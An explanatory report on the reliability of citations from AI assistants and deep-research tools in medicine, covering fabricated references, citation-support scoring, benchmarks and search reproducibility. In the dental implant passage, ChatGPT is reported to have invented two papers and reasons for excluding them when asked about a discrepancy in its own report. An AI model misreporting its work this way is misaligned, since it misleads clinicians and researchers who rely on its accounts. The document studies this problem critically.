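In the neurocritical care test, 54% of fabricated references lacked an identifier such as a DOI, compared with 26% of the others. A missing identifier is therefore a reason for suspicion, but all eight of DeepSeek's fabricated references had identifiers.

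### What librarians got from free tools in 2024

Ettien and colleagues, a group of health librarians in Massachusetts, published their comparison in October 2026 but collected the data in August and September 2024. Companies have since replaced most of the model versions the librarians tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5. Ettien and colleagues describe their results as a baseline for that time.

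Between four and seven librarians tested each tool with two requests. One was for papers on "teach-back", in which patients repeat their instructions in their own words before leaving hospital. The other was for papers on low-bacteria diets and their effect on sepsis or length of stay. The librarians then asked for more papers up to three times and looked up every reference in PubMed, in the journal and on the web.

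| Tool, August–September 2024 | Fabricated, counting every reference shown | Fabricated, counting each reference once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% | 81% |
| Copilot | 42% | 73% |
| Gemini | 63% | 72% |
| Claude | 27% | 40% |
| Perplexity | 3% | 6.5% |
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 0% |

The percentages in the second column are higher because different librarians often received the same real papers, while ChatGPT never repeated an invented one. The first column is closer to what one person would have seen. Copilot's 73%, for example, overstates the risk to a single user, for whom about four references in ten would have been false.

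The two best tools, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, appear to rely on searching. Perplexity is a search engine that writes answers from web pages. Ettien and colleagues suggest that OpenEvidence may retrieve references from existing medical collections instead of generating them. OpenEvidence's perfect score is based on few distinct papers, since it gave all five librarians the same six on the diet question.

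The request about diets asked for "real" articles, and the one about teach-back did not. ChatGPT and Claude fabricated a smaller share of their references on the diet question, but Copilot and Gemini fabricated a larger share. Because the subject also changed, the test can't show whether the word "real" made any difference.

### Why search reduces the problem without ending it

A model with search can copy a reference from a record it has just retrieved. It can still invent one when the user asks for something the results don't contain, or when it fills in details from memory.

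In the cardiology test, Di Febo and colleagues found no fabrications among the 154 references that ChatGPT-5 supplied in lists of up to ten. In the second round, ChatGPT-5 had to match the length of the published reviews (11 to 22 studies), and ten of its references (17%) were fabricated. All ten came after the eleventh place in their lists, and nine were in the list of 22 studies on a broad, emerging topic.

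Di Febo and colleagues conclude that fabrication increases with longer lists and newer topics. Their data can't separate the two effects, because the longest list was also on an emerging topic. A list of 14 on an established topic contained no fabrications, which suggests that length alone is not enough to cause them. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT-5 ran out of suitable papers before it reached the required number. Asking for "up to 22" studies may reduce this problem, although nobody tested that wording.

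In the dental implant test, ChatGPT's report counted 13 papers but cited only 11. When Bencze and colleagues asked why, ChatGPT invented two papers, with titles, summaries and reasons for excluding them. It said one of them, "Artificial intelligence in dentistry: applications and trends", covered implants only superficially. This explanation also contradicted the report, which had counted both papers as included.

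Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search and step-by-step reasoning in the 13 models they tested. They requested batches of 10, 20 or 30 references in a strict format, and the models may have written many of these from memory even though search was available.

Results also vary between deep-research products. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Keplinger and colleagues in which several agents wrote a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, while roughly half of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity had fake authors or titles. Some of these may be real papers listed with the wrong authors.

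*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked a larger sample, the links cited by ten search-equipped systems, mostly from 2025. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of all links met this definition. Some of them may have led to real pages that the archive had missed, and a real paper can be cited with a false address.

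Rao and colleagues report that deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for chatbots with search. The agents' average comes mainly from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the chatbots.

In a separate set of questions from 32 fields, healthcare had one of the highest shares of dead links of either kind, at 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

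Rao and colleagues gave these three models a program that tests each address, and the models could replace any that failed. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used the program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. The program tests only whether a page exists, so a link to the wrong paper would pass.

### Fabricated references in published medical papers

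Some of these references have appeared in published papers. For *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record its identifier pointed to, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the mismatched references that remained after filtering.

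Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of the software's findings and confirmed 91% of them. The increase coincides with the spread of AI writing tools, but Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research papers.

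Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many references had titles that appeared in no index, and attributed the rise since 2022 to language models. In a sample of papers from PubMed Central, the free archive that Topaz and colleagues also used, this excess reached 0.27% of all references in August 2025.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) presents the two audits side by side. Their rates for 2025 measure different things, though the numbers are similar. The *Lancet* rate, one in 458 (0.22%), is a share of papers, while Zhao and colleagues' rate is a share of references. A thousand papers with about 51 references each, the average in Zhao and colleagues' sample, would contain about 140 fabricated references by their estimate and about three by the *Lancet* count.

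Much of the gap must come from references without a PubMed identifier, which Topaz and colleagues left out. These made up 23% of all references and probably a much larger share of the fabricated ones, so the *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues may have overcounted, because their figure would include any rise in unmatched titles that had a cause other than fabrication.

Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions. According to a 2026 statement from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the *Lancet* audit, 18 of the 30 references in one paper were false. Other articles had already cited some of the fabricated references, and some had reached systematic reviews that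 inform patient care. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

Fabricated references that get published also make later checks harder. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. An assistant that searches an index with such entries could retrieve a false reference without fabricating it.

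### Real papers that are retracted or out of date

A reference can pass all these checks and still be unusable. Journals retract papers when errors or misconduct make the results unreliable, but the paper usually stays online with a notice attached, so its DOI still works and its title and authors still match. A chatbot without search might cite a vitamin C trial that was retracted for invented data, because its training text could include hundreds of earlier citations of the trial and only one copy of the retraction notice, or none. A search tool can make the same mistake if its index copied the abstract before the retraction.

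Testers have measured how often assistants cite retracted papers much less than they have measured fabrication, and fabrication tests can't reveal it. Ettien and colleagues counted a paper as real if it existed, without judging its quality or how recent it was, so a retracted trial on low-bacteria diets would have counted as a success. OpenEvidence's score of 0% fabricated therefore doesn't show whether it cited retracted papers.

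Superseded papers raise a similar problem. Cochrane publishes updated reviews under the same or a similar title, and each version has its own DOI. An assistant that cites the old version gives a correct reference to a conclusion the reviewers may since have changed. Older versions have also had more time to collect citations, so a model is more likely to cite them.

PubMed labels retracted articles and links many older versions of reviews to their updates, so readers can usually identify a retracted article or outdated review by opening its PubMed record. Cochrane requires its reviewers to look for retraction notices and published corrections to the studies they include.

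## Whether cited papers support the claims

A reference can be real, up to date and correctly printed without supporting the sentence it follows. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the references ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic guidelines with the PubMed records and found 49.34% correct in every detail. The researchers call this figure an upper bound on reliability because they did not check whether the papers supported the advice.

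Suppose an assistant answers the vitamin C question with a paragraph and five references. A reader can check the papers to see whether each one supports the sentence that cites it, and whether any sentence lacks a citation it needs. But the finished answer doesn't show whether the assistant wrote the paragraph from those papers or wrote it from memory and added them afterwards, so testers have to experiment on the system to find out.

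### Citation precision and citation recall

*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the two usual scores for a cited answer. A judge, either a doctor or a language model, decides whether the cited text supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. US public research agencies funded the work, and its lead author is not the Wang who tested query writing.

```
citation precision = citations that support their claim at least in part
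                     / all citations

citation recall    = claims that their citations, read together, fully support
                     / all claims
```

These scores share their names with search recall and precision but measure something else. An answer that makes one claim and cites one good trial for it scores 100% on both, even if the assistant missed 19 other trials.

The table applies the formulas to an invented answer about vitamin C, citing invented papers.

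| Claim in the answer | Papers cited | What the papers cover | Citations that help | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who take 1 g a day have colds about 8% shorter | Trial A, review B | A: adults, 1 g a day, 8% shorter. B: zinc only | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| The effect is larger in children | Trials A and C | A: as above. C: children, 1 g a day, 14% shorter | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Taking 1 g after the first symptoms also shortens a cold | Trial D | Adults who took 8 g on the first day | 1 of 1, in part | No |
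| High doses can cause diarrhoea | None | – | – | No |

Four of the five citations help, so citation precision is 80%. Two of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 50%.

Small changes to the scoring rules affect both precision and recall. If the judge gives no credit for a trial of the wrong dose, precision falls to 60%. If the tester leaves out the uncited claim, recall rises to 67%. If a single paper must support the whole claim, recall falls to 25%, because neither trial A nor trial C alone compares children with adults.

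### How software checks a citation

Most large tests use software to judge whether cited papers support the claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the best known program, SourceCheckup, to test seven models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Four of SourceCheckup's developers describe an earlier version in *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for AI (HAI).

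A model writes medical questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The assistant under test answers each question and lists its sources. The program then splits the answer into single statements, fetches the sources, and asks GPT-4 whether they support each statement. A statement passes if at least one source the answer cites supports it. In the vitamin C answer, the claim about adults would pass because trial A supports it.

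The developers had doctors judge hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This does not show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a doctor, because a consensus cancels out individual mistakes, so a single doctor would usually also agree with it more often than with one colleague.

Wang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they compared several automatic judges with doctors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

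| Judge compared with doctors | Do the citations together fully support the claim? | Does this one citation help to support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive-MedNLI, built for medical inference | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Two small open models were better judges than GPT-4o, and the specialised medical model was the worst. Wang and colleagues suspect that the open models were trained on more medical text, but nobody outside the companies can check that. An automatic score therefore depends on the judging model, so scores from different judges are not comparable. Doctors disagreed more about single citations than about whole claims, probably because weak support is hard to distinguish from none.

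### Where the checks go wrong

Judges often see only a paper's abstract, although the support for a claim about side effects may be in a table on the eighth page. In *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked human writing against cited abstracts. For their benchmark, BioLitBench, they extracted 246,102 claims from 2,042 published biomedical articles, most of them reviews. Their software classified 87.6% of the claims as following from at least one cited abstract. The others must be a mixture of claims that rest on the full text, human citation errors and mistakes by the software. The figure is rough because the software was a small model trained for medical inference, the type that agreed least with doctors in the MedCite tests. It still suggests that an assistant should not be expected to reach 100% when the judge reads only abstracts.

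Claims that combine findings from several papers cause a different error. SourceCheckup requires a single source to support each statement, so it would mark the claim about children as unsupported, although the two trials together justify it. Reviews contain many such comparisons. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the judge all of a claim's citations at once, but the judge then has to notice if the two trials used different doses.

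The most dangerous mismatches are those in which the source covers a different population, device or dose, because the source looks right at a glance. In one of the Stanford examples, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use lower currents. A judge that checked only whether the source was about defibrillators would have missed the error. Another answer stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a study that had found the opposite.

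Semantic search makes it more likely that a cited paper is about a similar but different subject. When Wang and colleagues used it to find support for a claim about chlorotoxin, it returned a paper about calitoxin, a different toxin. Keyword search gave better citations in their tests, since a paper that supports a claim usually has to name the same drug or gene.

Judges can also reject good support if they lack medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues use the example claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. A study might report only raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and the judge has to know that this indicates cardiac injury.

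### How often support is missing

Wu and colleagues gave seven models 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

The earlier version of the test, from February 2024, covered five models and 1,200 questions. As few as 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. For GPT-4 with search, up to 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of answers were not fully supported, which matches the later test. The two tests used different questions and models, so the match is weak evidence that nothing had improved.

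The unsupported statements must be concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. The type of question explains part of this concentration. In the 2024 test, sources fully supported only 30% of GPT-4's answers to questions based on Reddit posts, a lower share than for the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate questions. Stanford HAI points out that patients without a doctor at hand, who might rely on the answers most, therefore get the answers least supported by their sources.

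Deep-research agents produce longer texts with more references, and they seem to have the same problems. In Keplinger and colleagues' dermatology test, most of the references OpenAI's agent gave could be traced, but Wong and colleagues report that more than half of its cited statements misrepresented the source in at least one way. The agent misread results, cited findings out of context or added details that were not in the paper. Keplinger and colleagues counted subtle inaccuracies, so their figure should be higher than one from a check for broad support alone.

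Some passages have no sources. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) had four tools write a review of what the eye can reveal about general health, their area of expertise. They ran the tests in February and March 2025. OpenAI's agent wrote the best text, but several sections lacked citations, mostly towards the end of the longer versions. Experts spotted descriptions of trials that had never taken place, while other readers found nothing wrong. In several places, the agent also paraphrased earlier reviews when it should have used the original studies, so it could repeat another reviewer's mistake and cite a real paper for it.

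It is hard to say how many sentences should have a citation. Experts gave a reference for only 43% of individual claims in the textbook chapters that the next benchmark uses as its standard, so those chapters would fail a test that required a citation for every claim. Some references may cover several claims in a row, and some facts, such as the definition of a disease, need no citation.

### MedProbeBench and sources on the right topic

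In *MedProbeBench* (April 2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues asked 17 systems to write 50 chapters about tumour types. They call the texts clinical guidelines, although the expert versions come from the World Health Organization's classification of tumours, a reference work mainly about diagnosis. GPT-4.1 split each text into single claims, then scored how many of the 5,133 expert claims each system had covered and whether its citations were sound.

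| System | Expert claims covered | Claims with an accessible source on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-v1.5-pro, an open research agent | 45% | 96% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 45% | 86% |
| o4-mini deep research | 44% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 35% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 34% | 49% |
| Baichuan-M3-Plus, with search | 28% | 97% |

Liu and colleagues call the right-hand column "factual consistency", but the judge decided only whether the claim and the source concerned the same or a closely related topic. The defibrillator answer would pass, and so would a claim that vitamin C halves the length of a cold if it cited a trial that found no effect. A claim failed if its source was off topic or if the software could not open the page, so Claude's 49% may partly reflect dead or blocked links. The calculation also leaves out claims without a link, so a system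 that cited a source for only one claim in fifty would score 100% if that source passed.

Liu and colleagues compared the judge with experts on 200 claim-reference pairs and found substantial agreement (kappa = 0.79). The score is therefore reliable for what it measures, but it doesn't test whether the cited paper supports the claim.

Their "search effectiveness" score, which measures how well a model finds the experts' sources, has a similar weakness. It gives 60% of the weight to the share of expert references found and 40% to the number of references listed, whether or not the experts cited them. MiroThinker-v1.5-pro had the best score, 0.496. If it listed as many references as the experts did, it found only 16% of theirs, and it could not have found more than half however many it listed.

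Across all systems, coverage averaged 19% for claims about treatment, 22% for claims about telling similar diseases apart and 29% for claims about disease mechanisms. It was higher for plain facts and clinical features.

### Papers attached after the writing

An assistant can retrieve papers and then write an answer from them, or write the answer first and then look for papers that match each sentence. Wang and colleagues tested both methods, and a combination, with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions from two biomedical question sets. The citation score in the table is the F1 of citation precision and recall.

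| Method | BioASQ: correct answers | BioASQ: citation score | PubMedQA: correct answers | PubMedQA: citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then write and cite | 93% | 52 | 76% | 56 |
| Write from memory, then find citations | 88% | 80 | 51% | 79 |
| Retrieve and write, then search again for each sentence | 93% | 84 | 76% | 86 |

On PubMedQA, writing answers from memory and then searching for citations got about half of the answers right, yet its citation score was far higher than that of a method that got three quarters right. Searching for a finished sentence finds the paper most similar to it, and PubMed is large enough to contain a match for many wrong answers. For example, if an assistant has already written that vitamin C shortens colds, searching for that sentence will tend to find the trials that found an effect. Citation scores are therefore useful only alongside an accuracy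 score.

The combined method kept the correct answers and had the best citations. It still added some of those citations after writing the answer, so they may help a reader check a claim that was not based on them.

Testers can check whether papers influenced a text by withholding them. Han and colleagues did this on 20 review topics with the writing component of the AutoSurvey system. They gave it all the papers, none, half, or papers meant for another section, and compared the results with the published human review. Without any papers, it scored 4 points higher for synthesis, 6 for reasoning and 11 for form, and 7 points lower for writing, on a scale where 100 is the human level. The underlying model had evidently learned enough about the subjects to produce text that resembled the human review. Only a separate measure of agreement with the evidence distinguished text written with the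 right papers from text written with none or the wrong ones. Similarly, GPT-5.1 did slightly better without search than with it on the Cochrane questions described earlier.

### OpenScholar

OpenScholar, an open system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, retrieves papers before writing and checks its citations afterwards. Asai, He and colleagues describe the design in a preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), and *Nature* published the work in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

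The system searches 45 million open-access papers, which its developers split into 234 million passages of up to 250 words, so it can find results that appear only in the body of a paper. A semantic search finds the 100 closest passages. A model also turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, and the system takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword. A web search adds ten more results from academic sites. A second model then reranks the passages by processing each one together with the question, with a limit of three passages per paper and a bonus for papers with many citations.

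A language model then drafts an answer that cites particular passages. It writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as a note that results on some subtopic are missing, searches again if necessary, and revises. A last step checks the citations. For paywalled papers, the system has only the abstract. Its preference for highly cited papers probably disadvantages small or recent trials.

Asai and colleagues tested the system on questions from computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, using a collection of papers that ended in January 2023. They report that its citations were as accurate as those of experts, while GPT-4o without search invented 78% to 90% of its citations. GPT-4o is a weak baseline here because it had no papers to cite from. Matching the experts also doesn't mean that nearly all the citations were right. The highest citation score in the preprint's automatic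 comparison of five systems was 43 out of 100, while GPT-4o without search scored 1.

The experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who spent about an hour on each answer. Sixteen scientists compared 108 of these answers with OpenScholar's. They preferred the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar 70% of the time and a smaller version 51% of the time. Much of the advantage came from broader coverage, which is easier for a system that reads hundreds of passages than for a person with an hour. The preference doesn't show that each sentence matched its source. According to Nature Asia (2026), the developers stress that language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

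### What a ranking can certify

Han and colleagues argue that a higher score often can't show which system is better. In their example, writer A's score is 0.8 times the share of the necessary papers it receives, and writer B's is 0.5 times that share. Writer A's search finds 20% of the papers and writer B's finds 40%, so their reports score 0.16 and 0.20, and B looks like the better writer. If both receive the same half of the papers, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.25. Testing on more questions would not correct the mistake, because B has the better search every time.

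They propose checking the conditions before anyone looks at the scores. If two systems had different inputs and the effect of the difference could be large, the tester refuses to compare them. Otherwise, the tester declares a winner only under this condition:

```
difference in scores > sampling error + largest possible effect

of unequal conditions
```

Han and colleagues applied the rule to all 21 pairs of seven published systems that write literature reviews. A careful conventional analysis found a winner in 14 pairs. Under the rule, 11 pairs could not be compared. These included every pair with the top-ranked system, LiRA, because only LiRA had received the reference list of the review it was supposed to write. Seven of the 14 conventional winners were in the excluded pairs, and seven of the remaining ten pairs had a clear winner.

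Han and colleagues' full ranking gives each system a range of possible places. When every system received the review's own reference list, Elicit's systematic-review product could have been anywhere from third to tenth of 13, while their own agent, SCRIBE, came first or second. They designed both the agent and the test, and they used results on the test questions to decide which skills SCRIBE's training should emphasise, which gave it an advantage that the rule doesn't cover. Among the published systems that had the reference lists, AutoSurvey was clearly first when the testers scored whole reports, which had a median length of about 250,000 words, but no system was clearly first at a fixed length.

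Even a certified rank shows only that a text agrees with a published, human-written review. The experiment without papers showed that a text can do this without using the evidence, and Han and colleagues state that a high rank does not prove clinical safety.

Liu and colleagues ran each system once per task on MedProbeBench. The two best systems, both versions of MiroThinker, scored 0.631 and 0.614 overall. Without an estimate of sampling error, readers cannot tell whether the difference is real.

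### Answer engines for clinicians

Doctors may act on a short answer from OpenEvidence within minutes, so a wrong citation there is more likely to affect a patient than one in a draft review. *OpenEvidence*, a product review, reports a claim by the company's founder, Daniel Nadler, that it trained its model only on material it was entitled to use, at first from US government bodies and later under licence from publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Good sources may help, but the choice of sources doesn't show whether an answer represents them correctly.

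In October 2026, *Promise or Precaution* reported a small test in which 11 clinicians in six countries, who were also the study's authors, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate. The score for argument and evidence was lower, at 75%. They scored each answer as a whole. A doctor who knows an answer is right can rate it fully accurate even if one of its citations leads to the wrong trial, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether the citations support individual claims.

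Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. Readers need to know whether a source suits the patient and the setting, which *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats as a separate question from whether the source exists and supports the claim. For example, a US guideline may fully support a sentence recommending a scan that a rural clinic in Kenya can't offer.

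Few claim-level results exist for medical assistants. The closest are the MedProbeBench scores for two models from the Chinese company Baichuan, both with search and specialised medical training. Their cited sources were on the right topic for 95% and 97% of the claims with links, among the best of the 17 systems, but their answers covered only 34% and 28% of the experts' claims. If the sources do support the claims, which the benchmark did not test, these models would suit a doctor who wants a brief, well-sourced answer.

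Experts agree more readily about the reputation of a source than about what it supports. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, experts rated the reliability of the sources that the two chatbots cited, with a kappa of 0.84 for one set of sources and 0.94 for the other. ChatGPT mostly cited US medical institutions, health organisations and pages for patients, while DeepSeek more often cited recent studies and reviews. A citation to a respected journal is therefore a reliable sign of the source's quality, but it doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

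Checking the claims takes much longer than getting the answer. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that models answered background questions within seconds, but people needed 10 to 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the answers. A doctor with five minutes can check perhaps one claim, by opening the cited paper and seeing whether its patients, dose, comparison and outcome match the claim.

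## Repeating, documenting and reporting a search

Readers can check a citation by opening the paper. To check whether an assistant missed other papers, they would have to repeat its search, but the same question may return a different list on another day or in a colleague's account.

### Why the same question gives different lists

An assistant that writes its own search terms picks the words partly at random. For the vitamin C question, it might search for "ascorbic acid common cold duration" in one run and "vitamin C upper respiratory infection trial" in the next, and these bring back different papers. Agents vary more because each search depends on what the last one found. A plain semantic search varies less because the same model turns the same question into the same vector. Repeated runs can also agree completely, as GPT-5.5's screening decisions did in Devani and Fox's study.

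The index behind the tool changes too. Elicit advertised 126 million papers when Lau and Golder tested it and 138 million in May 2026. This growth affects a ranked list more than a Boolean search. New papers never push old ones out of a Boolean result, and PubMed stores the date on which each record entered the database, so a searcher can remove the later ones and recover nearly the original set. A ranked list is often cut off at a fixed number of results. Suppose an assistant returns the 500 best matches and an eligible vitamin C trial ranks 498th. If three new papers rank above it, the trial falls to 501st and disappears from the results. A date limit would bring it back only if the tool applies the limit before cutting the list and no older papers have since joined the index.

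Companies also change the software. A review that started in late February 2025 and took the average 67 weeks would end in June 2026. In that time, according to its announcements, Elicit added a trial register, keyword search, research agents and new screening models. Cochrane requires a search within the twelve months before publication, so a team that had used Elicit at the start would have to search again with a changed version of it.

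Users can't always find out which version of a chatbot they are using. The librarians who worked with Ettien and colleagues document searches as part of their job, but three of the seven who tested ChatGPT gave no model version and a fourth wrote only "auto". For Gemini, OpenEvidence and Perplexity, nobody recorded more than "free". Some of these gaps arose because the group had not agreed beforehand on how to record versions. Ettien and colleagues also note that a chatbot may draw on a user's earlier conversations.

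| What varies | What a team can record | Can someone else then repeat the search? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's random choices | Prompt, settings, complete output | Not exactly, but several runs show how much the results vary |
| Papers in the index | Date of search, any date limits | Partly |
| Model and software version | Version, if the product shows it | Only while the company still offers it |
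| Ranking method | Usually nothing, because companies seldom publish it | No |
| Length of the list | Number of results kept | The number yes, the papers near the cut-off no |

The most useful thing to save is the full list of results with identifiers, exported on the day of the search. It lets others repeat the screening and compare the list with a later one, though it doesn't make the search itself repeatable.

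### How much results vary in practice

Few researchers have measured this. Klerings cites a single study for the finding that Elicit answers the same prompt differently.

For *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*, Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues (2025) searched Elicit on 18 April 2023 for the studies in an umbrella review conducted without AI. They ran the same search three times and got 246, 169 and 172 results. At least 77 papers in the first list were therefore missing from the second. The second and third lists were almost the same length but could have contained quite different papers, because the counts don't show how far the lists overlapped.

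The variation matters most if it affects eligible studies. After checking Elicit's results against the umbrella review's criteria, Bernard and colleagues accepted six articles, three of which were already in the review. They report that only the umbrella review found another 17 articles. That would make Elicit's recall 3 out of 20, or 15%, slightly below the 17.6% that Lau and Golder calculated by treating 17 as the review's total.

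Ettien and colleagues measured variation between people. Several librarians gave each tool the same request, and the group then calculated a consistency score:

```
consistency = views of real papers
              / number of different real papers
              / number of librarians
              × 100
```

A view is one librarian receiving one paper, and it counts once even if the tool repeats the paper to that librarian. Suppose five librarians ask about vitamin C and receive ten different real papers, with 20 views in total. Each paper reached two of the five librarians on average, so the score is 40%. This estimates the chance that any particular librarian received any particular paper of the ten.

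The weakness is that the score can't fall to zero, because at least one person must have seen each paper. If a tool never gave two people the same paper, it would score 25 with four librarians and 14 with seven. Ettien and colleagues warn about this and call the score a rough value. One remedy is to leave out one librarian who saw the paper and calculate the share of the others who also saw it. If two out of five people saw a paper, that share is one out of four, or 25%. The last column of the table applies this correction, using the group sizes from the first session. The correction is approximate because the published scores combine two sessions and the groups changed.

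| Tool, August–September 2024 | Published score | Lowest possible score | Other librarians who saw the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 87 | 17 | 84% |
| Perplexity | 63 | 17 | 56% |
| Claude | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| Copilot | 32 | 14 | 21% |
| Gemini | 24 | 20 | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 21 | 17 | 5% |

The order stays the same, but Gemini and ChatGPT gave almost every librarian different papers. The score leaves out fabricated references, which the tools rarely repeated, so for ChatGPT it covers only the minority of references that were real. Some of the variation probably arose because testers used different versions of the tools. Copilot's testers, for example, used both its "Creative" and "Balanced" modes.

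A high score doesn't mean a complete search. OpenEvidence scored 100 on the diet question by giving everyone the same six papers.

In the cardiology study, Di Febo and colleagues phrased each question in four ways, from "What are the impacts of cardiac resynchronization therapy in heart failure?" to an instruction to find accurate references. The wording made no significant difference to the share of relevant papers or key references. Their conclusion that current tools interpret varied questions consistently goes further than their data. They compared the quality of the lists, but two wordings can each produce nine relevant papers out of ten without sharing a paper. They also ran each prompt only once, with the conversation history cleared, and acknowledge that they did not measure variation between runs. With four topics and four wordings, each tool gave only 16 answers, so a moderate effect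 of wording could have gone unnoticed.

The best measurement of a software update's effect comes from data extraction, in which reviewers copy details such as the species or study length from each paper. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues used one Elicit account to extract ten items from each of 56 papers, taken from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They then had colleagues repeat the work in other accounts with the same prompts and files. Before they analysed the results, Elicit announced on 16 May 2025 that it was moving all users to a "high accuracy" mode, so they ran everything again on 26 June.

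| Compared with the first run | Same value | Same supporting quote | Same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another account, before the update | 90% | 46% | 30% |
| After the update | 77% | 10% | 0% |

About one in ten extracted values changed without the update, and nearly one in four changed with it. Some of these changes may have been corrections. The quotes varied much more than the values, so a reader who follows up an extracted value may find a different passage from the one the reviewers checked. Elicit had announced the update, but Lagisz and colleagues note that it doesn't publish technical details of its models, so they could record little more than the update's date.

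### Elicit's move to two kinds of search

Elicit acknowledged in the May 2026 announcement of its new systematic-review product that semantic search is "less transparent and reproducible" than keyword search. Users can now run both, and the software removes duplicates and reports the searches.

Elicit added the keyword half of its search in October 2025. According to Elicit's *Introducing Keyword Search*, a language model drafts a Boolean query from the user's question, and the user can edit it. A query run on PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov returns exactly what those sites would return. The final report includes the search string, so anyone can repeat this part of the search without an Elicit account.

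Keyword searches of Elicit's own collection are harder to repeat because only Elicit holds that collection, and it keeps growing. Elicit's help page *Keyword search in Systematic Reviews* also states that queries of the collection can't use the asterisk for word endings. The "ascorb*" in the vitamin C query would work on PubMed but not on Elicit's larger collection, where the searcher would have to write out every form of the word.

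The May 2026 announcement claims that the product is "reproducible, traceable, and auditable at every step", which doesn't fit its own description of semantic search. Readers can tell that a search took place if a report gives the question, the date and the number of results, but they can't expect the same papers if they run it again.

Systematic reviews already accept some search methods that nobody can repeat, such as writing to experts, which Cochrane strongly encourages. Reviewers can use semantic search as well, provided that they report what each source contributed and the keyword searches would be sufficient on their own. If a review includes 20 trials and keyword searches found 17 of them, readers can check how those 17 were found and can see that the other three came from a search they can't repeat.

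Elicit's combination of keyword and semantic search does not meet the standard for a Cochrane review by itself, for two reasons. First, the keyword searches cover PubMed and one trial register, while Cochrane also requires its own register of trials and, for teams with access, Embase. Teams can fill this gap by uploading records from elsewhere. Second, the 95% recall Elicit advertises applies only to semantic search. The recall of a keyword search depends on the query, and a poor query drafted by a model misses the same trials every time anyone runs it.

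### Rules for reviewers and developers

The main guidance on AI in reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis). Thomas and Hair describe its history in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. It began with a survey that drew 164 responses, and a first version appeared in September 2024. Since summer 2025 it has consisted of three papers, which cover recommendations for each role, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them.

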